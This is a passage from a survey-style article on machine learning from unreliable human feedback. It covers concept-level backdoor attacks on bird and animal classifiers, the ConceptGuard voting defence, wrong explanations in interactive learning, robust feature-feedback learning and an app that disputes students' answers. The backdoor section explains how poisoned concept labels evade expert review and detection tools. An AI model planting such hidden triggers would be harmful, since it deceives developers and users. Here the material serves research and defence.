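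The backdoor has no effect until the trigger reaches *f*. Because *f* receives only concept values, the attacker needs a photograph that makes the concept predictor *g* output the trigger. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could not write values directly into the concept layer, but they did so in their main experiments. They ran *g* on test photographs, overwrote the trigger concepts, and counted how often *f* then named the target species. This measures what *f* has learned, but not whether an attacker could produce a suitable photograph.

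Lai and colleagues addressed that problem in a small demonstration, in which a second network altered the test photographs. The alterations made *g* output the trigger for 72% of the photographs, and the attack succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% when they wrote the trigger in directly. They call this an initial demo and say the altered photographs need to look more like the originals.

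An attacker who could overwrite 20 concept values would hardly need a backdoor, because entering a pelican's typical properties would probably make even a clean model answer "pelican". The attack therefore matters mainly when the attacker controls the photograph but not the concept values.

### How often the attack succeeds

The attack success rate is the share of test photographs of other species that the model assigns to the target species once the trigger is present. In the main test on CUB, the attacker altered 5% of the training photographs and used a trigger of 20 of the 116 concepts. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same group that proposes a defence, reports that CAT succeeded 44.7% of the time and CAT+ 89.7%. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell only from 81.7% to 78.0% with CAT and 78.7% with CAT+. The attack paper gives lower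 success rates for the same setting, 35.9% for CAT and 87.5% for CAT+.

On the animal dataset AwA2, with a trigger of 17 concepts out of 85, the companion paper reports success rates of 48.2% and 63.8%.

Altering more of the data made the attack more effective. On CUB, CAT's success rate rose from 6.9% with 1% of the photographs altered to 59.3% with 10%, and CAT+'s rose from 57.7% to 93.0%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also dropped further, to about 75% when 10% were altered.

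These results are for a single target species, and an unusually easy one. Lai and colleagues also tried 50 different targets on CUB with 10% of the data altered. CAT+ achieved 93.0% on the usual target, the second-highest of the 50 results. Its median success rate works out at about 23%, and for five species it was below 2%. CAT's median was about 33%, so the refined version did worse than the basic one on a typical target.

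### Why routine checks miss it

Developers normally test a model on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain the trigger. Only someone with a clean model for comparison would notice a three-point fall in accuracy. A developer whose data was corrupted from the start would see 78% and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

The attack also changes few concept labels. Altering 20 of 116 concepts on 5% of the photographs changes less than 1% of all concept labels, compared with 10% in Park and colleagues' mildest test.

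Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to find 30 altered records in a set of 60. The experts classified 52%, 48% and 48% of the records correctly, about the same as chance. One marked 59 of the 60 as altered, while another marked only three. GPT-4 with vision scored between 43% and 48% in three attempts. One expert complained that many unaltered labels were wrong too, which made the altered ones hard to pick out.

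The experts were told not to rely on the photographs or the species names, which made the task harder than a real inspection would be. They could not use the most obvious clue, a gull labelled "pelican".

An existing detection tool, Neural Cleanse, also failed. For each species, it works out what change to an image would make the model choose that species, then flags any species whose change is unusually small. It flagged two species the attacker had not targeted and missed the real target. The tool looks for a trigger in the image, but CAT's trigger is in the concepts.

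Counting the photographs of each species would have revealed more. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, 30 per species. Altering 5% of them moves about 300 photographs into the target species, raising its count from 30 to about 330. Even the lowest rate tested, 1%, would triple the count. An attacker could spread the changes over several targets, but the published results do not cover that case.

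CUB is usually cleaned by a majority vote on each concept within a species, which could make the attack worse. Lai and colleagues skipped the vote and kept the labels for individual photographs. If a developer applied the vote after the attack, the 300 altered photographs would outnumber the 30 genuine ones, and every photograph of the target species would receive the trigger. The vote would remove the trigger only if the genuine photographs were in the majority.

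### Splitting the concepts and taking a vote

The companion paper's defence, ConceptGuard, replaces the single model with several models that each use different concepts. It has four steps:

1. A program converts the name of each concept into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the concepts into *m* groups with similar meanings. "Grey wings" and "brown wings" would probably end up together.
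2. It makes *m* copies of the training data. Each copy has all the photographs and species names but only one group of concepts.
3. It trains a separate concept bottleneck model on each copy.
4. When someone submits a photograph, each model votes for a species, and the one with the most votes wins. In a tie, the species that comes first in the dataset's numbering wins.

If the trigger is "olive eyes", only one copy of the data contains it. The model trained on that copy may vote for the attacker's target, but the other models can outvote it. This defence works only while most of the models are unaffected.

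Lai and colleagues derive a certificate for each photograph, meaning a number of trigger concepts that provably cannot change the result. Let *y* be the winning species and *N_y* its number of votes when the training data is clean. For any other species *l*, let *N_l* be its number of votes. The certified size is

σ = ( *N_y* − max over *l* ≠ *y* of [ *N_l* + 1(*y* > *l*) ] ) / 2

The term 1(*y* > *l*) equals 1 if species *l* has a lower number than *y*, and 0 otherwise. It gives lower-numbered rivals an extra vote because they would win a tie with *y*.

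Each concept belongs to exactly one group, so a trigger of *k* concepts can affect at most *k* models. In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the winner to the strongest rival. Each switch narrows the margin by two, because the winner loses a vote and the rival gains one. The winner is therefore safe as long as *k* is no more than half the margin.

Suppose there are ten groups, and seven models vote for species 50, two for species 12 and one for species 90. Species 12 would win a tie, so it counts as having three votes, and the certified size is (7 − 3) / 2 = 2. If two models switch from species 50 to species 12, species 50 still wins by five votes to four. If a third switches, species 50 loses by five to four.

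Lai and colleagues also calculate a stricter guarantee for a whole test set. A given trigger affects the same groups for every photograph, so the program can calculate the accuracy that would remain for each possible set of affected groups and report the lowest. With four groups, two of them affected, there are six sets to check.

In the main test on CUB, ConceptGuard with four groups cut CAT's success rate from 44.7% to 11.6% and CAT+'s from 89.7% to 17.2%. On AwA2, six groups cut CAT's rate from 48.2% to 13.7% and CAT+'s from 63.8% to 9.2%. Without an attack, the vote was slightly more accurate on CUB than a single model (83.0% against 81.7%). Under attack, it scored about 79% on ordinary photographs, barely recovering the lost accuracy.

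### What the certificate covers

With four groups, the margin is largest when all four models agree. The certified size is then 4 / 2 = 2 for the first species in the numbering and (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 for every other species, which covers a single trigger concept. The CUB experiment used 20 trigger concepts, and certifying a prediction against that many would usually take a unanimous vote of 41 groups, with fewer than three of the 116 concepts per group. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the fall to 11.6% and 17.2%, which is an experimental result.

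The defence may have worked anyway because it split the trigger. If the 20 trigger concepts were spread evenly over four groups, each model would receive only five. In the attack paper's tests on a single model, with 5% of the data altered, five-concept triggers succeeded 2.0% of the time for CAT and 28.4% for CAT+. Those triggers were not fragments of the 20-concept trigger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

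The proof also does not account for the altered species names. It assumes that a model is unaffected if its group contains no trigger concept. But every copy of the training data includes the renamed photographs, so even a model trained without "olive eyes" learns from crows and gulls labelled "pelican". All its votes could differ from those of a model trained on clean data. Strictly, the certificate applies only to an attacker who changes concept labels but not species names, whereas the attack in the experiments changed both. On ordinary CUB photographs, each of the four models lost four to six points of accuracy under attack.

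The measured protection also depended heavily on the number of groups. The table gives attack success rates with 5% of the training data altered.

| Number of groups | CUB, CAT | CUB, CAT+ | AwA2, CAT | AwA2, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 44.7% | 89.7% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 42.8% | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 48.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 67.5% |
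| 6 | 23.8% | 20.1% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

On AwA2, four groups gave no protection against CAT, and five gave none against CAT+. This is probably because changing the number of groups also changes how the trigger concepts are divided among them. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance which number will work. Ten groups did well in all four columns, but the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Ten groups were also less effective on CUB when the attacker altered 10% of the data, with attack success rates of 25.9% and 43.9%.

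A longer trigger could also defeat the defence. With 23 trigger concepts and 10% of the CUB data altered, CAT succeeded 47.0% of the time against a single model and 48.2% against ConceptGuard with four groups. All these tests used triggers from the original attack, so the results do not show what an attacker who knew about the grouping could achieve.

Lai and colleagues also report large reductions in attack success for 13 target species on CUB, but their figures for undefended models conflict with those in the attack paper. For example, the defence paper gives CAT+ a success rate of 95.1% on species 48 with 5% of the data altered. The attack paper gives 4.5% for species 48 and 95.1% for species 52, both with 10% altered. For eight of the 13 species, at least one undefended success rate is higher in the defence paper, which makes ConceptGuard's improvement look larger. Until someone resolves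 the conflict, the comparison is weak evidence that the defence works for most targets.

### Replications and later defences

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated either the attack or the defence. The attack paper's appendix includes some of ConceptGuard's results, but the numbers are identical and the two papers share several authors. Sinha and Zhang describe both methods in their 2025 survey. No later defence designed for backdoors in concept labels appears to exist.

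Two papers from 2026 address a related problem, in which the training data is clean but an attacker changes the concept values while the model is in use. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) adds a training penalty for predictions that a small change in the concepts could overturn. Sridhar reports that, on 15 CUB species, the smallest change needed to alter a prediction grew from 0.46 to more than 4,200, while accuracy fell by 2.2%.

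The second figure cannot be a true minimum. Each of the 312 concept values in his model lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model assigns two photographs to different species, a change of at most 17.7 is therefore enough to turn one photograph's concept values into the other's and alter the prediction.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use a different kind of vote. Their program flips each concept at random with a small probability, generates a picture with the changed concepts, and records the classifier's answer. It repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that it will not change if an attacker flips up to a certain number of concepts. The guarantee applies to the model as trained,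 so it would not reveal a backdoor the model had already learned.

The same study casts doubt on the idea that a concept layer makes a model safer. When Zhang and colleagues changed concepts in generated bird pictures, a concept bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than an ordinary classifier. The difference was statistically significant only when they changed five concepts at once. On a simpler dataset of ten everyday classes, neither model's predictions changed much.

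Research on attacks has moved towards triggers that occur naturally. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) targets models that write text about images. In one of its attacks, the model inserts a phrase chosen by the attacker whenever a particular concept appears in an unedited picture. The attacker does not have to alter the photograph, which avoids the difficulty CAT faces when the model is in use.

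### Labellers and users who lie

CAT assumes that the attacker can edit stored data, including species names. Someone hired only to label concepts has less power. Lai and colleagues define a weaker version of the attack for this case, but they mainly study the stronger one. The weaker version changes concept labels only on photographs that already belong to the target species, and it leaves the species names unchanged. Each CUB species accounts for 0.5% of the photographs, so this version could alter at most half of the 1% that was the lowest rate they tested.

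Interactive training further limits a dishonest labeller if the model chooses the photographs, because the labeller can lie only about those it picks. But each lie has more influence when the training set is small, and the labeller can adapt as the model changes. No published study appears to have measured what a dishonest labeller could do to a concept bottleneck model over many rounds.

Researchers have studied users who lie once the model is in use, though only in simulation. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), deliberately wrong interventions did less damage to embedding models than to other bottleneck models.

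That advantage disappeared when the training also taught the model to make good use of corrections. In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), the accuracy of such a model dropped sharply after a few deliberately wrong answers, on both CUB and a set of celebrity faces. The drop was even larger when the model chose which concepts to ask about. Training rewards the model for responding to corrections and treats them all as correct, so a model that learns to benefit more from an expert's help also becomes easier to mislead.

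ConceptGuard's certificate works better against a lying user than against the attack it was designed for. If the training data is clean, a user who changes *k* concept values can affect at most *k* models, and there are no altered species names to undermine the proof. When four models agree on a species, one false concept value cannot change the result. Grouping concepts by meaning helps because a false answer about wing colour may set several concepts at once, and most of them will probably be in the same group. For the same reason that one false value cannot change a unanimous result, an honest user cannot fix the result by correcting one concept if all four models agree on the wrong species.

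## Wrong explanations given as feedback

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), users correct the reasons behind a model's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. A user can give the right label but the wrong reason for it. A wrong reason can do more harm than a wrong label on one example, because it can teach the model to ignore a feature that it needs for thousands of examples.

### Marking a coloured patch as irrelevant

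Some photographs of skin lesions show a coloured patch next to the lesion. If the patches in a training set appear only beside benign lesions, a classifier can classify the training photographs correctly by detecting patches, and it will call a cancer benign if there is a patch beside it. Correcting labels does not help, because the predictions on the training photographs are already correct.

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), the program shows the user its prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it most. If an irrelevant patch stands out on the map, the user marks it, and the program uses the mark to retrain the model. Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed this kind of exchange in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* and called correct predictions that rely on irrelevant features "right for the wrong reasons".

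Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, turns each mark into new training examples. It copies the photograph, fills the marked pixels with random values and keeps the label, so a model that relies on those pixels does badly on the copies. They tested it on pictures of clothes with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the type of garment in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy of each training picture.

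Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had introduced another method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), in 2017. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_pred + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Mₙᵢ · gₙᵢ)²

L_pred is the usual error on the labels. gₙᵢ measures how much the model's output changes when pixel *i* of photograph *n* changes slightly. Mₙᵢ is 1 if the user marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore makes the output less sensitive to the marked pixels, whether or not the user was right to mark them.

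### How a wrong mark spreads

A hypothetical model with two features shows the effect a wrong mark can have. Let *e* be 1 if the lesion has a smooth edge and −1 if the edge is irregular. Let *p* be 1 if the photograph shows a patch and −1 if it does not. The model computes the score *ae* + *bp* and predicts "benign" if the score is positive. In the training photographs, every benign lesion has a smooth edge and a patch, and every malignant lesion has an irregular edge and no patch.

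The target score is 1 for benign lesions and −1 for malignant ones. With squared error on *n* photographs, the loss is

*n*(1 − *a* − *b*)² + λ(*Aa*² + *Bb*²)

*A* is the number of photographs on which users marked the edge as irrelevant, and *B* is the number on which they marked the patch.

Without any marks, all values of *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. One correct mark on the patch leaves *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 as the only solution with zero loss. One wrong mark on the edge instead leaves *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the model ignores the edge and relies on the patch in every photograph, including the ones nobody marked.

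If users make both kinds of mark, the ratio of *a* to *b* settles at *B* to *A*. With nine correct marks and one wrong one, the edge gets nine times the weight of the patch, and the model still correctly classifies a cancer with a patch beside it. With four correct marks and six wrong ones, it classifies that cancer as benign.

Lowering λ reduces the influence of every correction but does not change this ratio. However small λ is, a single wrong mark with no correct ones to offset it removes the edge from the best solution, because the patch fits the labels just as well.

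Wrong marks do less damage when the model has no shortcut to use instead. If the edge were the only feature, with 100 photographs and λ = 10, ten wrong marks would halve *a* but change no predictions. Mistakes therefore harm XIL most on data where labels cannot separate the real reason from a shortcut, which is also where XIL is most useful.

In a neural network, the penalty acts directly only on the marked pixels of the marked photograph. But the network uses the same weights for all photographs, so changing the weights for one also affects similar ones.

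Teso and Kersting showed in an experiment that explanations can strongly steer a model. They used small coloured grids that each satisfied both of two rules or neither, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. They picked one rule and simulated corrections that fitted it. One type of classifier moved towards whichever rule they had picked, while another, less suited to the task, barely changed. A user with the wrong rule in mind could presumably steer the first classifier just as well.

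Teso and Kersting did not test that case. For simplicity, they assumed that the simulated corrections were "correct and complete", meaning the user marked every irrelevant part and nothing else. They acknowledged that real corrections may be noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggested giving the corrected copies less weight. Reducing the weight of all the copies equally would not help in the two-feature example.

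### Tests with useless and incomplete marks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared how six XIL methods respond to imperfect marks. It used handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, again with grey squares whose shade indicated the class only during training. The squares reduced test accuracy from 98.8% to 78.9% on digits and from 89.1% to 58.3% on clothes.

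Four of the methods penalise attention to the marked area. RRR, RRR-G and RBR use the same kind of penalty but measure attention differently, and CDEP separates the marked area's influence from that of the rest of the picture. In HINT, users instead mark the part that the model should use. CE is CAIPI's method of adding corrected copies.

Friedrich and colleagues simulated three kinds of feedback. A correct mark covered the whole square or, for HINT, the whole object. An incomplete mark covered only the top half of that area. An arbitrary mark was a small rectangle at the top or bottom of the picture that touched neither the object nor the square, so it should have made no difference. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model that received no feedback.

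| Method | Digits, arbitrary | Digits, incomplete | Digits, correct | Clothes, arbitrary | Clothes, incomplete | Clothes, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
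| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

RRR came closest to the ideal. It gained a lot from correct marks, kept most of the gain with incomplete ones and changed little with arbitrary ones. CE also changed little with arbitrary marks, but it lost most of its benefit when the marks were incomplete, because half of the square remained in every corrected copy.

RBR's accuracy fell to about 57% on digits and 21% on clothes when the marks were arbitrary. CDEP improved almost as much on digits with arbitrary marks as with correct ones, so most of its gain there cannot have come from what the user marked. Friedrich and colleagues say this makes CDEP's reliability doubtful.

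They conclude that the methods are generally robust to feedback of varying quality, and that incomplete marks work nearly as well as correct ones. The table supports this for RRR on digits, but RRR-G and CE lost at least half of their gain there. HINT's results on clothes are hard to explain, since marking half of the garment helped but marking all of it did not.

The test also leaves out the most harmful mistake, which is marking the digit or garment itself as something to ignore, as happened with the lesion's edge. In another of their results, RRR needed only a few dozen correctly marked pictures, out of 60,000, to overcome the squares. A few dozen wrong marks of this kind might also change how a model classifies every picture.

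### When the map misleads the user

Even a careful user can give wrong feedback if the map is wrong. On the digits, Friedrich and colleagues found that one common type of map did not highlight the grey square, although the model's accuracy showed that the model relied on the square. A user who saw only that map would have had no reason to object.

Maps can also make a correction look more effective than it is. Friedrich and colleagues applied the six methods to real photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches. The highlighted share of the patch area fell from 33% to 17% on the type of map that RRR uses in training, but only from 64% to 59% on another type. None of the methods improved accuracy, which was 88.4% without feedback. Even when a mark is correct, the model may replace one wrong reason with another. After RRR had reduced attention to the patches, the maps highlighted dark corners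 in some photographs, a possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, doubt that such penalties work well even with good explanations. They argue that maps are an unreliable measure of what a model uses, and that the penalty and the label error can push the model's weights in opposite directions. In their experiments on small datasets, the RRR penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. They also cite Friedrich and colleagues as evidence that these methods often fail to improve on ordinary training. This claim fits the results on skin lesions but not those on digits and clothes, where RRR removed nearly all the damage.

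The disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. A penalty works well against a known shortcut in a known place, like the grey square. Tao and Shokri wanted models to learn the right feature from very few examples, and ruling out wrong features one at a time helps less with that.

Their alternative has users highlight the part of the picture that justifies the label. The program first trains the model on the labels as usual. It then blacks out everything outside the highlighted area and adjusts the model so that its internal features for the full picture resemble those for the masked version. It repeats these two steps throughout training. In one test, models learned from 50 triangles to tell whether a shape pointed up or down, then had to judge five-sided shapes cut from triangles. Accuracy was 71% with labels alone, 60% with the RRR penalty and 83% with the new method.

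Tao and Shokri assume that the highlighted area is enough to explain the label. They tested the method on two CUB species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which look alike except for the size of their beaks. The explanation was a small square over the beak. If a user put the square over a branch instead, the second step would make the features of the whole picture resemble those of the branch, and only the label step would work against the mistake.

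### Naming the feature that separates two examples

Users can also explain a correction in words. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) study a method in which a user, whom they call the teacher, does this by naming a feature. The program predicts a new example's label and shows an earlier example with that label as its explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks. For example, the teacher might name "stripes" if the new example is a zebra and the earlier one is a horse.

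The theory assumes that all examples fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and that each pair of groups with different labels has a feature that separates them. With a perfect teacher, an earlier algorithm makes at most about *m*² mistakes, however many features there are. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

To allow for errors, they count exceptions, which are examples on which the teacher's answer does not fit the groups. An exception can be a mistake or an odd case, such as a platypus in a lesson about mammals. There are at most *k* exceptions in total, and at most *s* of them lead the teacher to name the same feature against the same group. The program can easily spot and ignore a named feature that the new example does not have. An error does harm when the named feature separates the two examples but not their groups.

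Treating exceptions as correct and adding groups to accommodate them can greatly increase the number of mistakes. With 312 yes-or-no features, as in CUB, one exception can turn a single group into at least 313, and the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of groups.

Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm, RobustDFF, instead waits until the teacher has named a feature *s* + 1 times before acting on it. At most *s* of those answers can be exceptions, so at least one is sound. In the invented example below, *s* = 1. The program already has one photograph, labelled "horse", and it predicts "horse" whenever no rule applies. The zebra in photograph 1 is standing on bare earth.

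| Photo | Prediction | Feature named by the teacher | Rule for predicting "zebra" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zebra on earth | horse | stripes | any photograph |
| 2. Horse on grass | zebra | grass (wrong) | any photograph |
| 3. Horse on a road | zebra | plain coat | any photograph |
| 4. Horse on a beach | zebra | plain coat | any photograph without a plain coat |
| 5. Zebra on grass | zebra | none needed | any photograph without a plain coat |

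After photograph 1, the program creates a zebra rule with no conditions, so it classifies every later animal as a zebra until the teacher's answers narrow the rule. For photograph 2, the teacher names the grass, which distinguishes this horse from the earlier zebra but not horses from zebras in general. The program records the answer but does not yet change the rule. It adds "plain coat" as a condition when the teacher names that feature a second time.

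A program that acted on every answer immediately would have excluded grass from the zebra rule after photograph 2 and labelled the zebra in photograph 5 a horse. But waiting causes a mistake on photograph 4 that this program would have avoided.

An exception can also start a rule of its own. RobustDFF deletes a rule if it collects too many conditions, or if the teacher names too many different features against it, since a rule based on a sound example would not attract so many. The total number of mistakes is at most

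(*m* + *k*)((*s* + 1)(*m* − 1) + *k* + 2)

In the zebra example, *m* = 2 and *k* = 1, so the bound is 15 mistakes, and the program made four. With ten groups and a perfect teacher, the bound is 110. Five exceptions raise it to 375 if *s* = 1, and to 915 if all five can involve the same wrong feature. As with label errors, a teacher's repeated mistakes do more harm than scattered ones.

A teacher who named the grass twice would defeat the program in the table. Setting *s* higher protects against this but delays every correct answer. The developer also has to estimate *m*, *k* and *s* or search for values that work. The analysis assumes the teacher always uses the same feature to separate the same two groups. A real user might say "plain coat" once and "no stripes" the next, and a program that counted these separately would take longer to learn.

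Dasgupta and Sabato also analyse a stream of random examples, of which a fraction ε are exceptions and at most a fraction σ involve the same feature and group. In a long stream, the rate of mistakes is at most proportional to (σ*m* + ε)*m* log(1/δ), where *m* is the number of groups and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. With ten groups, ε = 1%, σ = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this expression equals 0.6 before any constant factor. A guarantee of at most six mistakes in ten examples is weak, so the result is useful only when exceptions are very rare or there are few groups.

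### People who agree with a wrong explanation

Showing people a model's reasons can change their answers. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested this with 36 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers judged from census data, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model chose the cases by uncertainty sampling and retrained after every answer.

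There were three groups of 12 participants. One group only gave labels, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Each person answered 20 questions from a model at the start of training and 20 from one that had learned from 200 correct labels.

The effect of the explanations depended on how well people knew the task, which Ghai and colleagues measured with 20 practice questions. People who had done well in practice gave more accurate labels when they saw the explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The explanation made people who had done badly less accurate and more likely to agree with wrong predictions. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only just, and each group had only 12 people.

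The extra mistakes did not measurably harm the model. Twenty answers raised the early model's accuracy by 11.8 points with explanations, 11.7 with predictions alone and 13.7 with neither, but these differences were not significant. With so few people and answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Labels biased towards the model's existing predictions could also do more harm over hundreds of questions, because they would reinforce its errors.

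Explanations made people's trust more appropriate. Those who saw them trusted the early model less and the later one more, which did not happen in the other groups. Teso and Kersting found something similar when they showed 17 students a simulated model learning to classify small black-and-white images. 65% of the students believed the model had learned the correct rule when the explanations ended up highlighting the right pixels, compared with 12% when they highlighted the wrong ones. But those students had been told the correct rule in advance. The income task had no such rule, and participants who knew little about it had less to compare the explanation with.

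Participants could also comment on the explanations, and their comments show how hard it would be to use such feedback automatically. Of 258 comments, 45% contained too little information to use. In the most common kind of useful comment, with 81 examples, participants asked for a feature to count for more or less, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". A few people misread the chart. One objected that all the information pointed to a high income, but had overlooked a bar showing the low share of people who earn that much.

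Others objected that the model gave women a lower chance of a high income. That correction might reduce accuracy on census data, where men and women earn different amounts, but the people who made it may have meant that the model should not use gender at all. Whether such feedback is wrong depends on what the model is for.

Ratings of the explanations may help identify doubtful answers. Participants rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was correct. When they rejected a prediction, they also tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was correct, although this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A program could therefore give less weight to a rejection if the same person found the explanation convincing.

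### Whether to honour every correction

Giving less weight to some corrections conflicts with the principle that a system should always honour feedback so that users keep giving it. Teso and colleagues take this principle from Kulesza and colleagues, who developed it with EluciDebug, a program that sorts emails into work and personal. EluciDebug shows which words influenced a decision, and users can raise or lower each word's importance directly.

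The principle suits a personal email filter. Users decide what counts as a work email, and if they give a word the wrong weight, only their own messages are misfiled. Kulesza and colleagues also recommend making changes easy to reverse and showing users the effect of their feedback, which helps them find and undo mistakes. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that the principles conflict with one another.

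A shared skin-lesion classifier is different, because one doctor's wrong mark could affect other doctors' patients, and because the correct diagnosis does not depend on what the user wants. If the model followed every mark, it would be as unreliable as its least careful users, at least in cases like the two-feature example, where a single wrong mark can decide which feature the model uses.

Friedrich and colleagues warn that users may trust a model less if it does not directly use their feedback, but they also propose weighting feedback by how certain the user is. This would reduce the influence of people who know they are guessing, but not of people who are confident and mistaken.

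RobustDFF breaks the principle even for good teachers. In the zebra example, the teacher correctly names the plain coat, but the program makes the same mistake in its next prediction. A teacher who didn't know that the program was waiting for a second answer could reasonably conclude that it was broken. The program could reduce this frustration by reporting that it has recorded "plain coat" and will act on it if the feature comes up again. It could also show the teacher an earlier example that conflicts with the correction and ask which of the two is wrong.

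It is unclear how many people would stop giving feedback. In Ghai and colleagues' study, the model learned only from the labels, so comments on the explanations had no effect on it, but some participants still made the same complaint about a feature in question after question. They were paid and had only 40 questions to answer, so they may have been more patient than ordinary users. A mistaken complaint repeated in this way would eventually pass RobustDFF's threshold.

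## A phone app that questions its users' answers

In skeptical learning, a program can ask a person to reconsider an answer that it flags as doubtful. *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (Zeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for a phone app that asks students about their daily lives. Most of the research concerns one question, "Where are you now?". A model learns to infer the answer from sensor data, such as the phone's movement and nearby Wi-Fi networks, so that the app can eventually stop asking.

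Each round has four steps:

1. The model predicts where the student is.
2. If the prediction is uncertain, the app asks the student.
3. If the answer differs from the prediction and the model is confident enough that the answer is wrong, the app disputes it and asks again.
4. The program adds the student's final answer to the training data and updates the model.

Unlike a system that has learned to defer to an expert, the program examines a user's first answer before accepting it. But it never disputes the second answer, so it still relies on the oracle assumption there.

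### How often students mislabelled their own location

In *Skeptical Learning*, Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022) describe a later version of the method and test it on data from 72 students at the University of Trento in Italy. For a week, an app called i-Log sent the students a questionnaire about their location every half hour, and they answered 17,207 of the 27,111 questionnaires.

The researchers checked these answers against location data. Maps showed when a student was in a university building. To find a student's home, they grouped the places the student had labelled "home" and chose the group where the student spent the most time at night. For 32 students, Google's records also showed when they were travelling.

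Only 21.6% of the students had an error rate of 10% or less. Another 51.4% were wrong between 10% and 25% of the time, and 27.0% were wrong more than 25% of the time. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of students in a group of 37 but not in the full group of 72, so they probably leave some participants out. The positions were accurate only to about 108 metres on average, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the location data.

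In this version, the app records how often the model and the student have been right about each location. The model's confidence is its past accuracy for the location it predicts, multiplied by the score it gives the current prediction. The app disputes the student's answer if this confidence is more than a fifth of the student's past accuracy for the location they gave. Suppose the model has been right about "university" 60% of the time and now gives it a score of 0.5, so its confidence is 0.30. If the student's "home" answers have been right 90% of the time, a fifth of that is 0.18, so the app disputes "home".

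Zhang and colleagues used existing data and could not ask the students new questions, so they assumed that students would always give their true location when the app disputed an answer. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true cases of a location or reports false ones. For students who answered wrongly more than 25% of the time, skeptical learning scored up to 0.20 higher than a model that never disputed an answer. The gain was smaller for more careful students.

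The least reliable students tended to answer "home" or "university" whatever they were doing. About half of their test data came from journeys. The ordinary model recognised 13% of the journeys and the skeptical model 30%. The app disputed between 13% and 23% of answers, depending on how unreliable the students were. Disputing every answer worked best, which was inevitable because the answer students gave after a dispute was always true. Discarding the conflicting answers without asking again gave the worst results, probably because the examples that contradict a model are often the most useful for training it.

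### Measuring suspicion

Later work mostly measures suspicion using the model's probabilities alone. Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, give the usual definition:

S = P(ŷ | *x*) − P(ỹ | *x*)

Here *x* stands for the sensor readings, ŷ for the model's most probable label and ỹ for the user's label. Suppose the model gives "university" a probability of 0.75, "home" 0.15 and "travelling" 0.10. If the student answers "home", suspicion is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, and if the student answers "university", it is zero. If the probabilities had been 0.45 for "university" and 0.40 for "home", suspicion of the answer "home" would be only 0.05. The app disputes an answer when suspicion exceeds a threshold, such as 0.2.

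This measure ignores how reliable the student is, which can matter more than the model's confidence. Suppose a student answers correctly 95% of the time and divides the errors evenly between the other two locations. If the model's probabilities are accurate and its errors are independent of the student's, the answer "home" in the first example has an 87% chance of being right, despite the suspicion of 0.60. If the student is right only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 35%. Asking again does less harm than overruling someone, so the app may still be justified in disputing the careful student's answer, even though most of its objections to that student will be mistaken.

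### From random forests to Gaussian processes

Zeni and colleagues used a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the sensor readings and votes for a label, and the share of votes a label receives serves as the model's confidence in it. The trees vote even when the readings are unlike anything in the training data. If a student has so far answered only "home" and "university" and then visits a gym for the first time, every tree still votes for one of those two places, and nearly all may vote for the same one.

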